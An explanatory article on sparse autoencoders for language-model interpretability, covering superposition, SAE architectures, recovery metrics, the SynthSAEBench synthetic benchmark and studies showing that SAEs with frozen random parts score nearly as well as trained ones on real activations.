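# Why interpretability results change with the experimental setup: width, data realism and synthetic tests

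## Sparse autoencoders, probes and the setups in which they are tested

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train to break the internal numbers of a larger network, such as a language model, into parts that a person can name. One metric they use to rank SAEs on real language models is spurious correlation removal (SCR), which measures how cleanly an SAE lets them delete an unwanted concept from a classifier. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) tested SCR on artificial data with a known right answer and found that a perfect SAE scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones.

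Results about SAEs, and about the simpler classifiers called probes, often look clear in the original setup but can weaken, disappear or reverse when the data, the SAE or the language model changes. Researchers disagree about why this happens.

### Activations, features and superposition

A language model processes text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector of numbers for the token, called an activation. In Gemma-2-2b, a small open model from Google with 26 layers, each activation has 2,304 numbers. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as being in French or mentioning a dog.

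The linear representation hypothesis describes how a vector of numbers might hold such properties. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) sets it out in detail. Under this hypothesis, each feature has its own direction in the space of activations, and an activation is the sum of the directions of all features present, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. The best-known illustration comes from word vectors, where subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen". A feature may still be a complicated function of the text, because the hypothesis only concerns how features combine into an activation.

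A space with 2,304 dimensions can hold at most 2,304 directions that are all at right angles to one another, and a language model presumably needs many more features than that. Storing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition, and it forces some of the features' directions to overlap. Reading along one feature's direction then also picks up a little of every feature that overlaps with it, which is called interference.

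Elhage and colleagues showed that, under the right conditions, networks store more features than they have dimensions, even though the features then interfere with one another. They trained a tiny network to compress five features into two dimensions and reconstruct them. When all five were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important, at right angles, and dropped the others. When the features were sparse, meaning each was usually zero, the network stored more than two, in directions that were not all at right angles. Sparse features are seldom active at the same time, so they rarely interfere, and a nonlinear step at the output can filter out the little interference that remains.

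The nonlinear step matters because it can separate sparse features that share a dimension. If two such features point in opposite directions, a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, can separate them. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that a ReLU decoder approaches perfect recovery as the features grow rarer, while every purely linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. A network in superposition, which stores more features than it has dimensions, may store every feature or drop some. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) calls the second case partial representation.

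### How a sparse autoencoder works

If every activation is a sum of a few directions from a large stock, it should be possible to learn the stock from enough activations. An SAE attempts this. Its dictionary consists of latents, each of which has a direction and a rule for when it is active. For an activation $a$, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, write the encoder and the decoder as

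$$f = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(a - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{a} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The encoder subtracts a constant vector, computes one weighted sum per latent, adds an offset and applies $\sigma$, a function that sets most of the results to zero. What remains, $f$, holds one number per latent, and a latent is active when its number is above zero. The decoder multiplies each latent's direction (a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$) by its number and adds up the results to give $\hat{a}$, the reconstruction. Training adjusts the weights and offsets to reduce the loss

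$$\mathcal{L} = \|a - \hat{a}\|^2 + \lambda S(f) + \alpha \mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. $S$, weighted by $\lambda$, penalizes having many or strong latents. The last term, which some variants omit, discourages latents that never activate. No term rewards a match between latents and the network's own features. Researchers hope that accurate reconstruction with few latents will produce such a match, and much of the later dispute is about whether it does.

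The main variants differ in how they keep the number of active latents small, or in what they ask those latents to reconstruct:

- An L1 SAE, the standard kind, uses a ReLU and penalises the sum of the latents' values.
- A TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest values for each activation and zeroes the rest, with no penalty.
- A BatchTopK SAE keeps the largest values across a whole batch of activations, so that $k$ holds only on average and one token can use more latents than another.
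- A JumpReLU SAE zeroes a latent's value unless it passes a threshold, which training sets separately for each latent.
- A Matryoshka SAE must reconstruct the activation several times over, from nested parts of its dictionary (say the first 2,048 latents, the first 8,192 and all 32,768), which pushes common, general features into the early latents.
- A Matching Pursuit SAE has no separate encoder. It picks the latent that best fits the activation, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats the search on what is left.

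Two numbers accompany almost every SAE result. L0 is the average number of latents active at once. Explained variance is the share of the activations' variance that the reconstruction captures:

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|a - \hat{a}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|a - \mathbb{E}[a]\|^2}.$$

Explained variance is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always predicting the mean activation. Allowing more active latents usually makes reconstruction easier, so comparing SAEs by explained variance means little unless they have similar L0, the average number of active latents per input.

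In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with roughly 1, 4 and 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, then a production model of the AI company Anthropic. Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance. About 65% of the latents in the largest SAE were dead, meaning they never activated in a sample of ten million tokens.

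### Probes

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a label from activations. To build one for French, a researcher collects texts labeled "French" or "not French", records the model's activations on them, and fits a logistic regression. The regression finds a direction $w$ and an offset $\beta$ such that $w \cdot a + \beta$ is positive when the activation $a$ comes from French text and negative otherwise. Unlike an SAE, a probe needs labels, and it finds only what the researcher chose to look for. Shi and colleagues place a probe's success near the bottom of their scale of evidence, because the presence of a property in the activations does not establish that the network uses it.

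A k-sparse probe combines an SAE with a probe. The researcher runs the labelled texts through the SAE, selects the $k$ latents whose activity is most informative about the label, and fits a logistic regression on those alone. High accuracy with $k = 1$ means that a single latent corresponds well to the concept. If accuracy is high only once $k$ reaches 16, this suggests that the SAE has spread the concept across several latents.

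This makes k-sparse probing useful as a proxy metric, a score for judging an SAE on real activations when the true features are unknown. SAEBench, the standard collection of such metrics, also includes SCR and automated interpretation. In automated interpretation, one language model describes a latent and another uses the description to predict when the latent will be active.

### How researchers make synthetic activations

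With synthetic activations the true features are known, because the experimenter chose them. The usual recipe follows the linear representation hypothesis to the letter:

$$a = \sum_i c_i d_i + b.$$

The experimenter first chooses a unit-length direction $d_i$ for every feature, usually at random. For each sample, the experimenter then randomly generates coefficients $c_i$, which set how strongly each feature is active and are zero for most features. The sample is the sum of the directions, each multiplied by its coefficient, plus a constant vector $b$. The SAE receives only the resulting vectors.

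The settings within this formula vary widely. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a small generator with 100 features in 50 dimensions, exactly 5 of which are active in each sample. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) puts 3,200 features into 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso add correlations between features and hierarchies in which, for example, "golden retriever" can be active only if "dog" is.

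Suppose three features in two dimensions have directions $d_1 = (1, 0)$, $d_2 = (0, 1)$ and $d_3 = (0.6, 0.8)$, and $b$ is zero. If only feature 3 is active, with strength 5, the activation is $5 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4)$. But $(3, 4)$ is also $3d_1 + 4d_2$, so someone who sees only the vector cannot tell whether one feature or two produced it.

Sparsity breaks the tie. The true account uses one feature with strength 5, and the false one uses two whose strengths add up to 7, so a limit on active latents and an L1 penalty both favour the true account. Suppose a TopK SAE with $k = 1$ already has the three correct directions in its encoder and decoder. The dot products of $(3, 4)$ with those directions are 3, 4 and 5. The SAE keeps only the largest, so it activates feature 3 at strength 5, which is correct. The discarded values, 3 and 4, are interference, since features 1 and 2 were absent.

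### Measuring whether an SAE found the true features

An SAE can reconstruct activations well even when its latents do not match the features. In 2022, researchers at the AI company Conjecture trained simple L1 SAEs on synthetic activations and found that the SAEs could recover the known directions. But when the L1 penalty was too weak, they also saw SAEs with low reconstruction error and poor recovery. Synthetic tests therefore measure recovery separately, usually with two scores.

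The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) measures how closely the directions of an SAE's latents match those of the true features. An algorithm pairs latents with features one to one so that total similarity is as high as possible, where the similarity of a pair is the absolute cosine of the angle between its two directions. MCC is the average similarity over the pairs. If the SAE has fewer latents than there are features, the average leaves out the unpaired features.

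F1 measures how well each latent detects when its best-matching feature is present. Precision is the share of the times the latent was active at which the feature was present, and recall is the share of the feature's appearances at which the latent was active. F1 is $2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall} / (\text{precision} + \text{recall})$, and the reported score is the average over latents.

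An SAE can have perfect explained variance and MCC but still miss a feature, as the three-feature example shows. Suppose each feature appears alone in a third of the samples, and an SAE has just two latents, pointing along $d_1$ and $d_2$. It can reconstruct every activation exactly, so its explained variance is 1. Its MCC is also 1, because each latent matches a true feature perfectly. But neither latent represents feature 3. Whenever feature 3 appears, both latents activate by mistake, so each has a recall of 1 but a precision of only one half, and F1 is about 0.67. Adding a third latent that points along $d_1$ and never activates would lower MCC to $(1 + 1 + 0.6)/3$, or about 0.87, which is still high for an SAE that cannot detect one of the three features.

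### Two meanings of width

"Width" in this literature can mean SAE width, the number of latents in the dictionary, or model width, the number of dimensions in the activation. Korznikov and colleagues, for example, use SAEs 32 times as wide as the activations they reconstruct, or 73,728 latents for Gemma-2-2b and 131,072 for the larger Llama-3-8B.

Widening an SAE gives it more latents to assign to features but leaves the activations unchanged, whereas widening the model changes the activations because the same number of features can spread out and overlap less. For random directions, the typical cosine between two features is about one over the square root of the number of dimensions, which gives 0.1 in 100 dimensions and about 0.02 in 2,304. How much width a model needs depends on how the features are read back. According to Shi and colleagues, a single linear map that recovers every combination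 of active features needs a width nearly proportional to the square of the number of active features, whereas sparse optimisation can work with a width roughly proportional to that number.

The number of features is distinct from both the number of latents and the number of dimensions, and for a real model it is unknown. An SAE can have more latents than the activation has dimensions but still fewer latents than there are features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark has 4,096 latents, 768 dimensions and 16,384 features because they expect the same ordering in SAEs for language models.

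### What a setup fixes, and how results fail to transfer

Researchers make at least seven choices before they score an SAE. The choices in the table come from Chanin's tests on a real language model.

| Part of the setup | Example from Chanin |
|---|---|
| Data | Text from The Pile, a public collection, in stretches of 1,024 tokens |
| Model | Gemma-2-2b, activations after layer 12 |
| SAE width | 32,768 latents |
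| L0 | 50 or 100 |
| Metric settings | How many latents a metric may read or delete, from 1 to 500 |
| Baseline | Earlier snapshots of the same SAE; in a separate test, an SAE with random weights |
| Random seed | One training run per SAE in one comparison, three in another |

In a separate test, 5-sparse probing gave a trained SAE an accuracy of 0.881 and an SAE with random weights and the same L0 an accuracy of 0.745. The trained SAE's score is therefore less impressive than it looks on its own. The random seed matters most when the SAEs being compared are similar. Chanin trained four close variants of a Matryoshka SAE three times each, and on several metrics a different variant scored best in each round of training.

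When a result fails to carry over from one setup to another, the effect can shrink or disappear, or the ranking can reverse. All three happen in Chanin's synthetic tests, where changing a single metric setting is enough to cause them. He measured how well each metric's ranking of 35 trained SAEs agreed with their ranking by MCC, on a scale where 1 is the same order, 0 is no relation and −1 is the opposite order.

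For k-sparse probing on concepts that combine two or three features, agreement fell from 0.87 at $k = 16$ to 0.48 at $k = 1$. This effect is smaller, and the metric remains usable with more care. For targeted probe perturbation, which checks whether deleting the latents for one class harms only that class's probe, agreement fell from 0.60 with 500 deletions to −0.03 with 10, where the score does not predict MCC. For SCR, agreement fell from 0.65 with 10 deletions to −0.64 with 500. Such a reversal does the most damage in practice, because a researcher who trusts the metric will systematically choose the worse SAE.

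A noisy measurement can hide a small effect. Chanin estimates that, with one evaluation run per SAE, two SAEs must differ by at least 0.008 to be told apart on the larger and more careful version of 5-sparse probing in SAEBench, and by at least 0.086 on SCR with 500 deletions.

Researchers interpret such failures in four ways. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso blame the method, arguing that an SAE that cannot recover features from data built to satisfy its own assumptions is unlikely to work on a real language model. Korznikov and colleagues criticize the metrics, because SAEs with frozen random parts score almost as well on real activations as fully trained ones. Others doubt the synthetic tests. They argue that vectors generated from a formula lack much of the structure of real activations, so neither success nor failure on them necessarily carries over. Still others would judge an SAE by whether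 it does a useful task better than a simple alternative, such as a logistic-regression probe.

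## The view that synthetic tests set a minimum standard

When an SAE performs badly on a language model, a common explanation is that the model's features are not directions that add up. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso designed SynthSAEBench to rule this explanation out. Every feature in their synthetic activations is a direction by construction, so the linear representation hypothesis holds exactly. They argue that if an SAE fails on this data, nobody should expect it to succeed on a language model, where the hypothesis may hold only roughly. They call this a lower-bound test and conclude that the design and training of current SAEs are at fault.

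The test can show that an SAE is inadequate, but an SAE that recovers the synthetic features may still fail on a language model because of properties that the synthetic data lack. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore recommend their benchmark as a complement to *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025).

There were also practical reasons to build SynthSAEBench. Many earlier synthetic experiments used fewer than ten independent features, and researchers usually built a new setup for each paper, which made results hard to compare. SAEBench is too noisy to reveal small improvements. Training an SAE on SynthSAEBench takes 15 to 20 minutes on one GPU, so researchers can repeat each experiment several times.

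### How SynthSAEBench generates an activation

The benchmark represents 16,384 features as fixed directions in 768 dimensions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso draw the directions at random, then adjust them for 100 steps to reduce their overlap. With 21 features per dimension, they still overlap a good deal, and the cosine between a feature and the one it overlaps with most averages about 0.15. This overlap exposes the SAE to the interference that superposition causes. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features would overlap about as much in a model the size of Gemma-2-2b. They also limited the number of features for speed, since the generator produces about 300,000 activations per second with 16,384 features but only 7,000 with a million.

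Each feature $i$ is active with probability $p_i$. These probabilities range from 0.4 to 0.0005 and follow a Zipfian distribution, as word frequencies do, so a few features are very common and most are rare. Concepts in natural data follow a similar pattern. This imbalance makes training harder because common features dominate the reconstruction error and rare ones provide few training examples.

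To decide which features are active in a given sample, the generator draws one number $g_i$ per feature from a standard bell curve and activates the feature if

$$g_i > \tau_i, \qquad \tau_i = \Phi^{-1}(1 - p_i),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve. A feature with probability 0.4 needs a number above 0.25, and one with probability 0.0005 needs a number above 3.29. If the generator drew the numbers independently, the features would be independent too. Instead it draws them from a joint Gaussian distribution in which some pairs of numbers tend to rise and fall together. Those features then tend to be active together, while each keeps its own overall rate.

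Chanin and Garriga-Alonso added these correlations because concepts that occur together in text are likely to be active together in a model. Earlier work had also shown that correlated features cause problems for SAEs. Storing every pairwise correlation would take about 268 million numbers, so they built the correlations from 25 random factors that all features share. At the benchmark's settings the correlations are weak, typically about 0.05, positive or negative, between two of the underlying numbers.

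The generator draws each active feature's strength from another bell curve, centered on 5 for the most common features and on 4 for the rarest, and replaces any negative value with zero.

The last ingredient is hierarchy. The generator arranges 10,880 of the features in 128 trees. Each tree has one feature at the top, which has four children, and the branching continues for two more levels, for a total of 85 features per tree. The generator then applies three rules:

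1. A child is inactive whenever its parent is inactive, so "golden retriever" never appears without "dog".
2. Siblings exclude one another. If "dog" and "bird" would both be active under "animal", the generator keeps one at random.
3. A child's strength rises and falls with its parent's strength.

The first two rules would make children active less often than intended, so the generator raises their probabilities beforehand. For example, if a child should be active in 2% of samples and its parent in 10%, the generator gives the child a probability of 20%, because only a tenth of those activations will coincide with the parent's. A further correction accounts for competition between siblings.

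The benchmark includes trees because they tend to cause absorption, in which a general latent fails to activate because a more specific latent already includes its direction. An SAE could represent a golden retriever with two latents, one for "dog" and one for the breed. But "dog" is always active when "golden retriever" is, so a single latent that points along the sum of the two directions can represent both. The sparsity limit favors this solution because it uses one fewer active latent, even though the "dog" latent then fails to activate for golden retrievers.

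After these steps, about 34 features are active in an average sample. The recommended SAE is deliberately narrow, with 4,096 latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso assume that it will learn roughly the 4,096 most common features, of which about 25 are active at once. They trained five architectures on 200 million samples each, at L0 values from 15 to 45, with five random seeds per setting.

### Which SAEs recovered the features

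Chanin and Garriga-Alonso publish exact scores for two values of L0. The table gives the averages over five seeds.

| SAE | F1 at L0 = 25 | MCC at L0 = 25 | Explained variance at L0 = 25 | F1 at L0 = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | 0.879 | 0.793 | 0.779 | 0.860 |
| JumpReLU | 0.732 | 0.753 | 0.795 | 0.824 |
| BatchTopK | 0.732 | 0.757 | 0.792 | 0.818 |
| Standard L1 | 0.556 | 0.604 | 0.765 | 0.578 |
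| Matching Pursuit | 0.446 | 0.693 | 0.835 | 0.444 |

At L0 = 25, the Matryoshka SAE detects features and matches their directions best, but only the standard SAE reconstructs activations less accurately. The Matching Pursuit SAE has the best reconstruction and the worst F1, so a researcher who chose between these two by explained variance would pick the one that detects features about half as well. The standard deviation of F1 across seeds is below 0.005 for every architecture, so chance does not explain the gaps in F1.

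The Matryoshka SAE's lead over the BatchTopK SAE depends on L0. Its F1 is about 0.15 higher at L0 = 25 but only 0.04 higher at L0 = 20, where its MCC is slightly lower (0.746 against 0.753). Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute the Matryoshka SAE's decline at low L0 to latents that almost never activate.

The Matching Pursuit result was new. This SAE picks its latents one at a time, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso think it exploits the overlap between directions, since a latent for an absent feature can still reduce the error if it happens to point along the remainder left by earlier latents. In support, they report that packing the features into fewer dimensions raised its explained variance but lowered its F1 and MCC. Many of its latents are also redundant. At L0 = 25, the best matches for its 4,096 latents include only about 3,400 different features.

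No SAE architecture detects features as well as a supervised probe. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained a logistic-regression probe for each of the 4,096 most common features, using two million labelled activations, and the probes reached an average F1 of 0.974. The probes had the advantage of labels, which the SAEs lacked, but their accuracy shows that the features can be detected from the activations despite the overlap. Like a probe, a JumpReLU latent compares a weighted sum of the activation's numbers with a threshold. A JumpReLU SAE could therefore match the probes if it had the right weights and thresholds, but training does not produce them.

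L0 also controls what kind of mistakes an SAE makes. With a higher L0, latents activate more often, which raises recall but lowers precision. None of the L0 values gave an F1 above about 0.88.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then varied the strength and structure of the correlations, the firing rates, the spread of feature strengths and the depth of the trees. Matryoshka SAEs generally still had the best recovery, and Matching Pursuit SAEs the best reconstruction. But when they made the strengths of active features vary widely, the standard L1 SAE, which usually does poorly, had the highest MCC, and they do not know why.

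### The claimed match with language models

A lower-bound test is more convincing if SAEs behave on it as they do on language models. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point to five patterns that researchers had already seen in SAEs trained on language models and that reappear in SynthSAEBench:

- Matryoshka SAEs do well on SAEBench despite poor reconstruction.
- Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstruct well but score poorly on SAEBench.
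- SAE latents detect concepts less accurately than logistic-regression probes.
- Raising L0 trades precision for recall.
- BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs perform almost equally well.

The evidence supports a weaker claim than their conclusion that performance on the benchmark transfers to real SAEs. The five patterns concern only how a few architectures rank and the direction of a few trends. All five were already known, so none is a successful prediction. Two would probably appear in almost any test, because a probe trained on labels should usually beat a method without labels, and letting more latents activate will usually raise recall and lower precision.

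The two patterns in which reconstruction and recovery disagree are more informative, because they could easily have come out differently. But the benchmark's design may still favor the Matryoshka SAE, because two-thirds of the features belong to trees, which suit nested dictionaries well. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) describes an earlier toy experiment with the same kind of parent and child features, in which standard SAEs absorbed the parents and Matryoshka SAEs reduced this absorption. Matryoshka SAEs have no such advantage on synthetic data without trees. When Korznikov and colleagues generated independent features with very unequal firing rates, Matryoshka SAEs recovered less than a tenth of them, whereas TopK SAEs recovered 43%.

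Tuning also affects the results. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso adjusted the JumpReLU SAE's training settings to suit the synthetic data, and they gave the Matryoshka SAE a new auxiliary loss that revives inactive latents more effectively. Both changes are reasonable when comparing architectures at their best, but the near-tie between JumpReLU and BatchTopK partly reflects fitting to the benchmark.

### When failure on an easy case counts

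The lower-bound argument is that an SAE that fails on the synthetic case will also fail on a language model, because the model has the same difficulties and more. But an SAE could fail on the synthetic case and still work on the model if the synthetic case is harder in some respect that affects the SAE's performance.

SynthSAEBench is easier in some respects. Each feature is exactly one direction, the formula accounts for the whole activation, and the generator can supply unlimited samples. It may be harder in other respects. In a later post about the benchmark, Chanin writes that he and his colleagues "intentionally designed this model to be difficult for SAEs". That is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of SynthSAEBench as a best-case scenario, which is accurate for linearity but not obviously for anything else.

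The benchmark probably has more interference between features than the real activations of a large modern model do. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso calculate that in a model with 6,000 or more dimensions, even ten trillion randomly placed features would have an average largest cosine below 0.1, compared with 0.15 in the benchmark. They defend the setting by comparing it to a billion features in a model like Gemma-2-2b, but nobody knows how many features such a model has. The generator also places feature directions without regard to which features are active together, whereas a trained network might keep those features further apart.

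The benchmark's trees are stricter than many real concepts. In the benchmark, a child never appears without its parent and two siblings never appear together, but a real text can mention a dog and a bird in the same sentence. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026), a theoretical paper, argues that dictionary learning, the family of methods to which SAEs belong, "cannot help splitting hierarchies". If so, an ordinary SAE will fail on strict trees however well a researcher trains it. How much this matters for a language model depends on how closely the model's features resemble such trees.

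Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge most of this. They write that they do not know how to set the number of features, the correlations, the degree of hierarchy or the amount of superposition, because the true features of a language model are unknown. Their generator leaves out features that are not single directions and simplifies the dependencies between the rest. They think the most important limit is that real networks have properties nobody has thought to model.

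Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond SAEs* that these settings matter a great deal. They generated activations in 768 dimensions with about 60 features active at once, and varied the number of features, from 3,072 to 12,288, and how unequal the firing rates were. Features were linear directions in all 16 of the resulting settings. When features were equally common, TopK SAEs matched the true directions with an average cosine of 0.98 for 3,072 features but 0.18 for 12,288. An SAE can therefore pass one linear test and fail another. Choi and colleagues say it is unclear which of their settings best resembles real activations.

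So failure on SynthSAEBench counts against an SAE only for language models whose features are at least as hard to separate as the benchmark's. This is a narrower claim than Chanin and Garriga-Alonso make. Their results still weaken the excuse they set out to remove, that SAEs fail because features are nonlinear. SAEs can fail even when the features are linear, so anyone who offers that explanation needs separate evidence for it.

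The case against SAEs is stronger if another method succeeds on the same data, because that shows the features can be found without labels. Choi and colleagues report that a method called ConSDL recovered nearly all the features in all 16 settings, including those where the SAEs did badly. ConSDL has no encoder. For each activation, it searches step by step for the sparse combination of dictionary directions that fits best, then updates the dictionary. It also penalizes using two very similar directions at once.

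*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) gives a reason for caution, because a similar method without an encoder failed there at 5,000 features. Its learned directions had an average cosine of only about 0.25 with the true ones, and its recovery was similar to that of SAEs. The paper attributes the failure mainly to the dictionary, since a better search cannot compensate for wrong directions. Choi and colleagues found similar evidence when they kept the dictionaries of trained ReLU SAEs fixed and replaced only the encoder with a search. The correlation between estimated and true feature strengths rose from 0.83 to 0.98 with 3,072 features, where the dictionary was good, but only from 0.16 to 0.17 with 12,288 features, where it was poor. ConSDL's advantage seems to come from using the search throughout training, so that the dictionary also improves.

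### The objection that the SAEs are too narrow

Another objection is that an SAE with 4,096 latents cannot give each of 16,384 features its own latent, so some failure looks guaranteed. MCC and F1 ignore the unmatched features, but these features are still present in the activations and add to the reconstruction error. Training can reduce that error by mixing them into latents that should represent other features, which is a form of hedging.

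Chanin and Garriga-Alonso accept that the mismatch causes mixing, but reply that SAEs for language models face the same mismatch. They therefore regard imperfect recovery "not as a confound but as the target problem". They think researchers need an SAE that learns some features cleanly even when it has no room for the others.

Chanin later built an SAE with 4,096 latents that has perfect MCC and F1 by construction, because he copied in the directions and activations of the first 4,096 features. The size therefore doesn't prevent a perfect score, but training does not lead to one. In the discussion of Chanin (2026), *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs*, he describes giving a 4,096-latent decoder the true feature activations and training only its directions. Even with this perfect encoder, MCC reached only about 0.87. The Matryoshka SAE's 0.79 is therefore much closer to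 what the usual training can achieve than it seems when compared with the maximum of 1.

The width explains far less of the shortfall in F1. Chanin had Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, propose and run experiments on SynthSAEBench in a loop, with occasional suggestions from him. Within about two days, it had raised the best F1 from 0.88 to 0.97, matching the supervised probes, and MCC to 0.84, all with 4,096 latents. Chanin had expected the narrow width to make such scores impossible. One of the changes was an encoder that makes an initial estimate, compares the resulting reconstruction with the activation and corrects the estimate. In a comment on the post, Bart Bussmann reported an F1 of 0.989 from a different addition, which switches off active latents that are unnecessary for the reconstruction.

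SAEs can also fail when they have enough latents. Korznikov and colleagues gave their SAEs exactly as many latents as there were features, and the correct L0. When all features were equally common, three of the four architectures still recovered almost none of them, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 99.9%. This result rules out a shortage of latents as the only cause of failure, but it does not isolate the effect of width, because the features overlap much more than those in SynthSAEBench.

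The improved SAE has not yet been shown to work better on language models. The self-correcting encoder seemed to break there at the setting that worked on synthetic data, and with gentler corrections Chanin could not tell its effect from the noise in SAEBench. He suspects that Claude fitted its changes too closely to one synthetic model, and he planned to test them on models with different properties. This outcome is consistent with the lower-bound argument, which does not imply that an SAE that passes will work elsewhere. A counterexample would be an SAE that scored badly on SynthSAEBench but clearly recovered a language model's features. To recognize one, researchers would need a trustworthy way to measure recovery on real activations.

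## The view that good scores on real activations prove little

Researchers have treated four results as signs that an SAE has found a language model's features: it reconstructs activations accurately, its latents are easy to describe, it does well at sparse probing, and its latents can be used to edit the model's behavior. After testing SAEs on both synthetic and real activations, Korznikov and colleagues conclude that an SAE can score well on these metrics without having learned true features.

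### Good reconstruction with few features found

The synthetic test targets explained variance. Korznikov and colleagues gave their SAEs the correct number of latents and the correct L0 for 3,200 independent features in 100 dimensions. In one version, every feature was active in 0.625% of samples. In the other, the rates ranged from about 6% down to about three in a million, to imitate the long tail of rare features in language models. They scored recovery by each true feature's cosine similarity with the closest latent.

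When all features were equally common, only the TopK SAE recovered them. The BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs still explained about 67% of the variance, although only 3 of the 3,200 features matched a BatchTopK latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. When some features were more common than others, all four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance, but the TopK SAE recovered only 43% of the features and the others 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common.

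Korznikov and colleagues attribute the TopK SAE's success to its strict limit of $k$ latents per sample, which allows fewer alternative solutions. A BatchTopK SAE lets the number of latents vary between samples, which should suit the data better because the true number of active features varies too. Its failure therefore suggests that training settled on a poor solution when a good one was available. The test is also unusually hard because it packs so many features into 100 dimensions.

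The recovery figure of 7% to 9% makes the failure in the unequal version look worse than it is, because it gives a feature that appears three times in a million samples the same weight as one that appears 60,000 times. The most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all feature activity, and the most common 43% for about 99%, so an SAE that learned only the most common 9% would capture much of the signal. Explained variance can also be high when recovery is low, because rare features contribute little to the reconstruction error. But for a researcher looking for a rare but important feature, such as one for deception, the low recovery figure is the relevant one.

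Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four SAEs on SynthSAEBench. With $k = 20$, the average cosine between true features and their closest latents was 0.64 for TopK, 0.44 for JumpReLU, 0.32 for BatchTopK and 0.31 for Matryoshka. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had found that Matryoshka SAEs recovered features best on the same benchmark. The two teams used different training settings and measures of recovery, so their scores are not comparable. But Matryoshka ranked first in one test and last in the other, so such choices can change how architectures rank even when the true features are known.

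### SAEs with frozen random parts

On real activations, nobody can count the recovered features. Korznikov and colleagues therefore built SAEs that training could not fully shape and checked whether the metrics would mark them down. They used three such baselines:

- A frozen-decoder SAE keeps its random decoder directions throughout training, and only the encoder learns.
- A soft-frozen-decoder SAE may adjust its decoder directions, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. After every training step, the procedure pulls back any direction that has moved too far.
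- A frozen-encoder SAE keeps its random encoder directions. It learns only the thresholds at which latents become active and the directions they write.

They trained these baselines and ordinary SAEs on activations from layers 12 and 19 of Gemma-2-2b and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, using 500 million tokens of web text. Their main results cover BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs. The table shows the BatchTopK scores for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b at an L0 of 160, averaged over three seeds.

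| SAE | Explained variance | 1-sparse probing | 5-sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The causal-editing score comes from a test called RAVEL. In a statement that Paris is in France, the experimenter replaces some of the latent values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". After a good edit, the model outputs Japan as the country Paris is in, but still outputs French as the language its people speak. The score averages success at changing the chosen attribute and success at leaving the others unchanged.

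For the remaining metric, automated interpretation, Korznikov and colleagues sampled 200 latents per SAE and used GPT-4o-mini to test each latent's description on 100 texts. Its predictions had an average accuracy of 0.90 for the fully trained BatchTopK SAE and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one. Some latents in these baselines had abstract descriptions, such as words for kindness or for future deadlines.

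Korznikov and colleagues think dictionary size explains much of the baselines' success at probing. Among 73,728 random latents, some will correlate with almost any concept.

### How close the baselines come

No single baseline comes close to the trained SAE on every metric. In the table, the soft-frozen SAE is the best baseline for reconstruction and causal editing, and the frozen-decoder SAE is the best for probing. The claim that the baselines match trained SAEs is too strong because it rests on comparing each trained score with the best baseline for that metric.

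Korznikov and colleagues also report significance tests for 30 pairs of a trained SAE and a baseline. The trained SAE scored significantly higher in all 30 on explained variance, in 21 on 1-sparse probing and in 20 on causal editing. Each SAE had only three seeds, so the remaining pairs are weak evidence that the trained SAE and the baseline perform equally well. Chanin found that rescoring the same SAE with new seeds also changes its results.

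Probing scores also make the two SAEs look closer than they are, because random guessing already scores 0.5. In 5-sparse probing, the trained SAE scores 0.349 above chance and the frozen-encoder SAE 0.231. The frozen-encoder SAE therefore has about two-thirds of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing, which is still a lot for latents with random encoder directions.

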